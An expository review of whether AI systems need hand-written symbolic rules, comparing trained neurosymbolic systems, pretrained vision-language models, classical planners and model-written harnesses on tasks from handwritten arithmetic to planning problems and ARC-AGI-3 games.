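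Much of the data that was out-of-distribution for a small network is familiar to a pretrained model. A network trained only on MNIST has never seen a photographed house number, but a model trained on images from across the web has probably seen many. This makes perceptual shift harder to test, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. Size shift and rule shift are easier to create. A model that recognises every digit may still fail to add two 50-digit numbers or to apply a rule that someone has just invented.

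### Training on each task or prompting a pretrained model

Stein and colleagues argue that pretrained models should replace networks trained for each task. They compared two ways of building a neurosymbolic system. In the first, a network learns to read the symbols by training through the program that computes the answer. In the second, a pretrained model passes the symbols to the program, and it needs only a few labelled examples in its prompt, with no training on the task.

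The table compares Scallop, the trained system, with 11 pretrained models on five tasks. The last column gives the best result among the pretrained models.

| Task | Examples in the prompts | Scallop, trained on the task | Gemini 2.0 Flash with a program | Best pretrained model with a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 5 | 97.5% | 81.5% | 86.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Handwritten arithmetic with three digits and two operators | 9 | 96.6% | 71.0% | 71.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
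| Family relationships in short texts (CLUTRR) | 2 | 40.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) |
| Questions about rendered scenes (CLEVR) | 2 | 75.0% | 76.5% | 90.0% (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) |
| Species of a leaf | 17 | 81.1% | 40.5% | 50.9% (GPT-4o) |

The pretrained models did much better on text and somewhat better on CLEVR, but the trained system did clearly better on handwriting and leaves. On the sums, the difference per digit was small. If errors are independent, GPT-4o read about 97 per cent of digits correctly and Scallop's network about 99.5 per cent. Because each sum has five digits, this led to a gap of more than 11 points in accuracy on whole sums.

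InternVL2.5, a model with 78 billion parameters, got 83 per cent of the sums right but none of the arithmetic expressions, probably because of the handwritten operators or the format of its replies rather than the digits. Larger models generally did better. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, accuracy rose from 7.5 per cent with 3 billion parameters to 79 per cent with 72 billion on sums, and from 25 to 90 per cent on CLEVR. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the remaining gaps may have narrowed since.

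Stein and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of trained systems to computation, data and programs. Each new task takes more computation because developers have to train the system again. A network trained on one dataset can learn that dataset's peculiarities, though broad pretraining makes this less likely. A network trained through a program can also learn wrong symbols that happen to give right answers, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut.

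Stein and colleagues looked for wrong symbols in the leaf task, where the program identifies a species from the leaf's margin, shape and texture. They picked 15 disagreements between Scallop and Gemini about each property, using only leaves whose species Scallop got right and Gemini got wrong. Ten people then judged whether Scallop's description of each leaf was correct. Stein and colleagues present the study as evidence that Scallop, the trained system, reached right answers through wrong descriptions.

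If so, some of Scallop's lead on leaves came from predicting properties that led the program to the right species but did not correctly describe the leaf. Such predictions work only with the program Scallop was trained on, and they would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the leaf looked like. But the study covers only selected disagreements, so it cannot show how common wrong descriptions were overall. A rater's "no" meant that Scallop's description was wrong, but Gemini's could have been wrong too. Where Gemini did describe the leaf correctly, the written rules were at fault, because they gave the wrong species for a correct description.

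Stein and colleagues accept that training is still useful when a specialised field has little in common with the pretraining data, or when a small device can't run a large model. They regard fine-tuning a pretrained model as a compromise that needs far less data than training from scratch.

### Three ways to answer a question about an image

A pretrained model can answer a question directly, pass the symbols it reads to a hand-written program, or write its own program. Stein and colleagues tested the first two with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a hand-written program, the model's accuracy stayed high as CLUTRR and CLEVR questions required more steps, but it fell behind when it reasoned in words. For the third, they gave one example, in which ChatGPT wrote and ran the wrong code for a CLEVR question.

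*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* compares all three approaches on the same images, using a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters. The tasks are to add two handwritten numbers, to tell whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and to check whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. Every system received the rule, either in words or as a circuit that applies it exactly. The table shows how accuracy changed when the number of digits or objects rose from three to seven.

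| Approach | Addition | Odd number of 1s | Shapes and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 27.0% → 1.9% | 71.7% → 50.1% | 65.1% → 66.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on answers for three objects | 79.7% → 1.4% | 99.8% → 52.0% | 100.0% → 57.8% |
| Model reads the image, a language model reasons | 50.2% → 30.7% | 51.1% → 50.5% | 58.3% → 56.4% |
| Program written by GPT-4o | 19.7% → 0.0% | 85.7% → 42.7% | 96.6% → 84.7% |
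| Model reads the image, written rules compute | 54.6% → 52.1% | 97.4% → 60.3% | 96.0% → 92.2% |
| The same, with the model fine-tuned on concepts | 86.5% → 53.1% | 99.8% → 83.8% | 100.0% → 97.4% |

After fine-tuning on answers, the model did well on images with three objects but no better than guessing on longer rows of 0s and 1s. Fine-tuning on concepts worked much better with seven objects because the model only had to learn to read the objects. The written rules worked at any length, and nearly all the remaining errors were misreadings.

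GPT-4o wrote logically correct programs, but they did badly on addition because they called a separate object detector that could not find the digits reliably. Having a large pretrained model elsewhere in the system therefore did little to help a correct program when one of its tools failed.

These results show that pretraining alone does not enable a small model to apply a simple rule reliably, but they do not settle the question for stronger models. Increasing the model to 32 billion parameters improved direct answers on addition and on shapes and colours, but accuracy on rows of 0s and 1s stayed near 50 per cent. The comparison did not include the largest commercial models, which can reason at length before they answer.

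With a stronger vision model, a program can add little or even make results worse. On human-written questions about CLEVR scenes, NePTune's flexible Python programs barely improved on its vision network alone. Programs restricted to logical formulas did much worse because many questions did not fit the formulas, including some that the network could have answered by itself.

### Planning with and without a planner

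Planning problems come with explicit rules, so they are a good test of whether a model still needs a separate program to apply those rules. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave planning programs and language models the same formal description of each task. The models could not use tools, and a validation program checked every plan.

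A second version replaced all the names with random strings. A planner doesn't depend on what names mean, but the change prevents a language model from using what it learned in training about trucks or driving.

| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
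| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary tasks than any of the planners, two of which had won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of its plans had more than 200 steps. With random names, it solved only 14 fewer tasks and nearly matched the best planner.

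Memory may explain part of that second result. In its written reasoning, Gemini consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, without the names. It never recognised the other four, but it solved only seven fewer tasks of those kinds than it had with ordinary names. Recognising old problems therefore cannot account for most of its success.

The models and planners did well on different kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 block-stacking tasks, and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 29. On tasks with planetary rovers, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 and Gemini solved 16. Using the better of these two systems for each kind of task would have solved 279 of the 360 tasks.

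This experiment shows that a strong model can often apply written rules without a planner, but it does not show that the rules are unnecessary, because every system had them. The planner also needs far less hardware. It ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. A language model can also return an invalid plan, so its users still need the rules to check its output.

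Using a planner still worked better when the problem was given as photographs. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on three sets of tasks. One set had 102 problems with real blocks, photographed from four angles by a camera on a robot arm, with solutions averaging 12 steps. The model either wrote the plan itself or translated the pictures and the goal into a formal problem for a planner to solve. Plans written directly by the models had low success rates on all three sets, and every method that used the planner did considerably better.

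The two studies, which seem to disagree about whether models can plan, allowed very different amounts of reasoning. He et al. capped each output at 1,024 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. In Corrêa et al., Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up to 65,536 tokens for reasoning, and it reached that limit on some tasks. He et al. also suspect that the direct plans were poor because the models did not reason at length. The result with photographs is therefore good evidence for using a planner when computation is limited, but weaker evidence that models cannot plan from images.

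The stronger model, GPT-5.2, had less trouble reading the scene than Qwen3-VL, which often missed relations between objects, such as which block stood on which. GPT-5.2 identified these relations about as well as it identified the goal. Both models were more likely to leave out a true fact than to add a false one. A single missing fact, for example that a block has nothing on top of it, can stop the planner from finding any solution.

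In these experiments, people had already written the rules about what each action does. Hao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation to Rules*, note that vision-language models describe a particular problem well but have trouble writing the general rules, which usually takes human expertise or trial and error in the environment. In their system, one model predicts the results of actions, and another writes the rules and revises them until a planner's results match those predictions. But if the predictions are wrong, the rules can match them and still be false.

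Written rules can also reduce the model's own computation. The household agent of Albinhassan and colleagues generated fewer tokens and needed fewer images than larger models that chose each action from an image. The robot planner of Duggan and colleagues likewise used less energy in training.

### Games whose rules nobody supplies

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out what the objects are, what each action does and how to win. Players earn points for completing levels and lose points for using more actions than humans did. Every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark launched in 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

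The rules of these games can't be written in advance, but people can write a harness, the program that manages a model's memory, tools and actions. A harness is written by hand but contains no knowledge of the particular game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that even a simple harness can affect the score substantially. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at a cost of $26,000 with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model selected. It scored 99.9 per cent at a cost of $19,000 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, although that run used a lower reasoning-effort setting.

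In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested whether models could write the harness themselves. Each model wrote one, played five games with it, and revised the code twice based on the results. They then tested all versions on 20 other games. The table compares some of their results with those of other harnesses. These results come from different sets of games, so small differences mean little.

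| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simple, preserves reasoning | Public | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Developed with human guidance | Public | 100 |
| Opus 5 | Written by the model | 20 public games | 40.0 |
| Opus 5 | Developed with human guidance | Public | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written by the model | 20 public games | 92.6 to 97.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simple, preserves reasoning | Semi-private | 99.9 |

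A harness developed with human guidance raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by more than 60 points, while GPT-6 Astra did almost as well without one. The harnesses also differed in ways other than human guidance. The best ones kept a complete record of play, while those that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 wrote for themselves mostly used short notes or consulted the model only occasionally.

Models were better at building a harness than at improving it. Two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the games used for feedback but by only 2.8 on the others (95 per cent interval −1.4 to 7.4). The models could have kept the old version, but they changed the code every time. Picking the version with the best score on the feedback games raised the gain on the other games to 4.5 points, but Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule only after seeing the results.

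A program written by a model can also represent the rules of a game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of an agent that played the 25 public games, all of which could write and run code. The first version only had to keep a description of the game in words, while the second also had to maintain a working simulation of it. The third received regular prompts to simplify that simulation. The fourth also received programs that replayed every recorded action and compared the predicted picture with the real one, cell by cell.

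| Model and reasoning effort | Words | Simulation | Simulation, simplified | Simulation, simplified and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with a verified simulation always scored highest, but its lead over the words-only version ranged from 2 to 13 points. Moving from the weakest model setting to the strongest raised the words-only version's score by 38 points. An unverified simulation often made the agent worse, perhaps because it took effort to maintain and could mislead the agent when it was wrong.

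Each version played each game only once per setting, so the smallest gaps may be chance. In a separate test by Lehmann and Vahdati, ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of about 4 points. The verified version also used substantially more computation. A simulation that matches every past observation may still be wrong about situations the agent has not met.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the difference between the two versions disappeared. At the model's highest effort setting, the words-only version completed every level with 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. The verified version still scored slightly higher, and it completed every level at a lower effort setting too. Rodionov cautions that the model came out after the games were public, so the result may not hold for unseen games.

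A smaller example supports the same conclusion. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry built around Gemma-4-31B, with added components to generate candidate actions, choose among them and, optionally, check for uncertainty. The entry's highest-scoring run had all of these components switched off.

### Scale or hand-written structure?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which use growing computing power eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. In his view, hand-written knowledge helps at first but then holds progress back. If he is right, a hybrid's advantage should shrink as models improve, and its fixed parts should eventually become the bottleneck.

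An early case comes from CLEVRER, a dataset of short videos of colliding objects, with questions about what happened, why, what will happen next and what would have happened if one object had been absent. Yi and colleagues, who built the dataset, also built a hybrid that combined learned perception and learned physics with a hand-written program executor. It did much better than the end-to-end models of the time. Ding and colleagues at DeepMind then outperformed it with a network that had no hand-written program and used attention, a general method for relating parts of the input to one another. The gain was especially large on questions about what would have happened without one of the objects.

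The winning network still relied on some human design. It first divided each video frame into objects, and its performance depended on this step. CLEVRER therefore supports Sutton's claim about written reasoning steps more than it supports a claim that structure in general is useless.

Several of the newer results fit his prediction. GPT-3.5 solved none of the planning tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the planners. On ARC-AGI-3, harness design mattered less for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models. In NePTune, the CLEVR formulas lowered the score of a capable vision model.

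The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the opposite view in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. He argues that language models have lasting weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation, so they should handle pattern recognition and leave planning to classical methods. His main evidence is that models that solved small Towers of Hanoi puzzles failed on larger ones, both in a 2025 Apple study and in the robot experiment of Duggan and colleagues. If he is right, models alone will keep failing as problems grow, and hybrids will remain cheaper.

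The first prediction has not held up well for the strongest models. Without tools, they solved large planning problems with hundreds of steps, and they kept most of that ability when familiar names were removed. The robot experiment compared a planner with a much smaller network trained to control an arm, so it provides little evidence about what a large reasoning model can plan. Small models still break down, as the tests with three to seven objects showed. The prediction about computation has held up much better, since planners needed a tiny fraction of the computation.

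Marcus himself calls the hybrid approach a starting point. He notes that the robot system was built for one purpose, whereas a general system would have to find the right structure for each problem on its own. He also describes Claude Code, a coding agent, as impressive but still prone to mistakes.

Marra and colleagues argue that symbolic parts are useful even if neural models don't fail. They note that leading models already use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers to answer questions and to produce training signals. They see the best opportunities in efficiency, safety constraints, certification and explanations. Some solvers handle problems with millions of variables, and a planner or proof checker can confirm an answer whatever method produced it. In protein design, for example, a neural model may struggle to satisfy several exact requirements at once, such as the number of each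 amino acid and the total charge, but a constraint solver can enforce them.

Their position implies that written rules will remain useful even after a model alone becomes more accurate. The planning study supports this directly, because the researchers relied on a validation program to identify the models' valid plans. But such a check needs a correct specification and, if it starts from an image, correct symbols.

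Models that write their own programs do not fully settle this dispute. Sutton's supporters can count them as a success for general methods, because nobody wrote the program for the task, and supporters of neurosymbolic AI can count them as hybrids, because an exact program still computes the answer. In practice, it matters who is responsible for the rules. A person who writes "stop at red lights" can check a system against that requirement, while a model that infers the rule from past drives may produce a program that fits all of them but omits a case.
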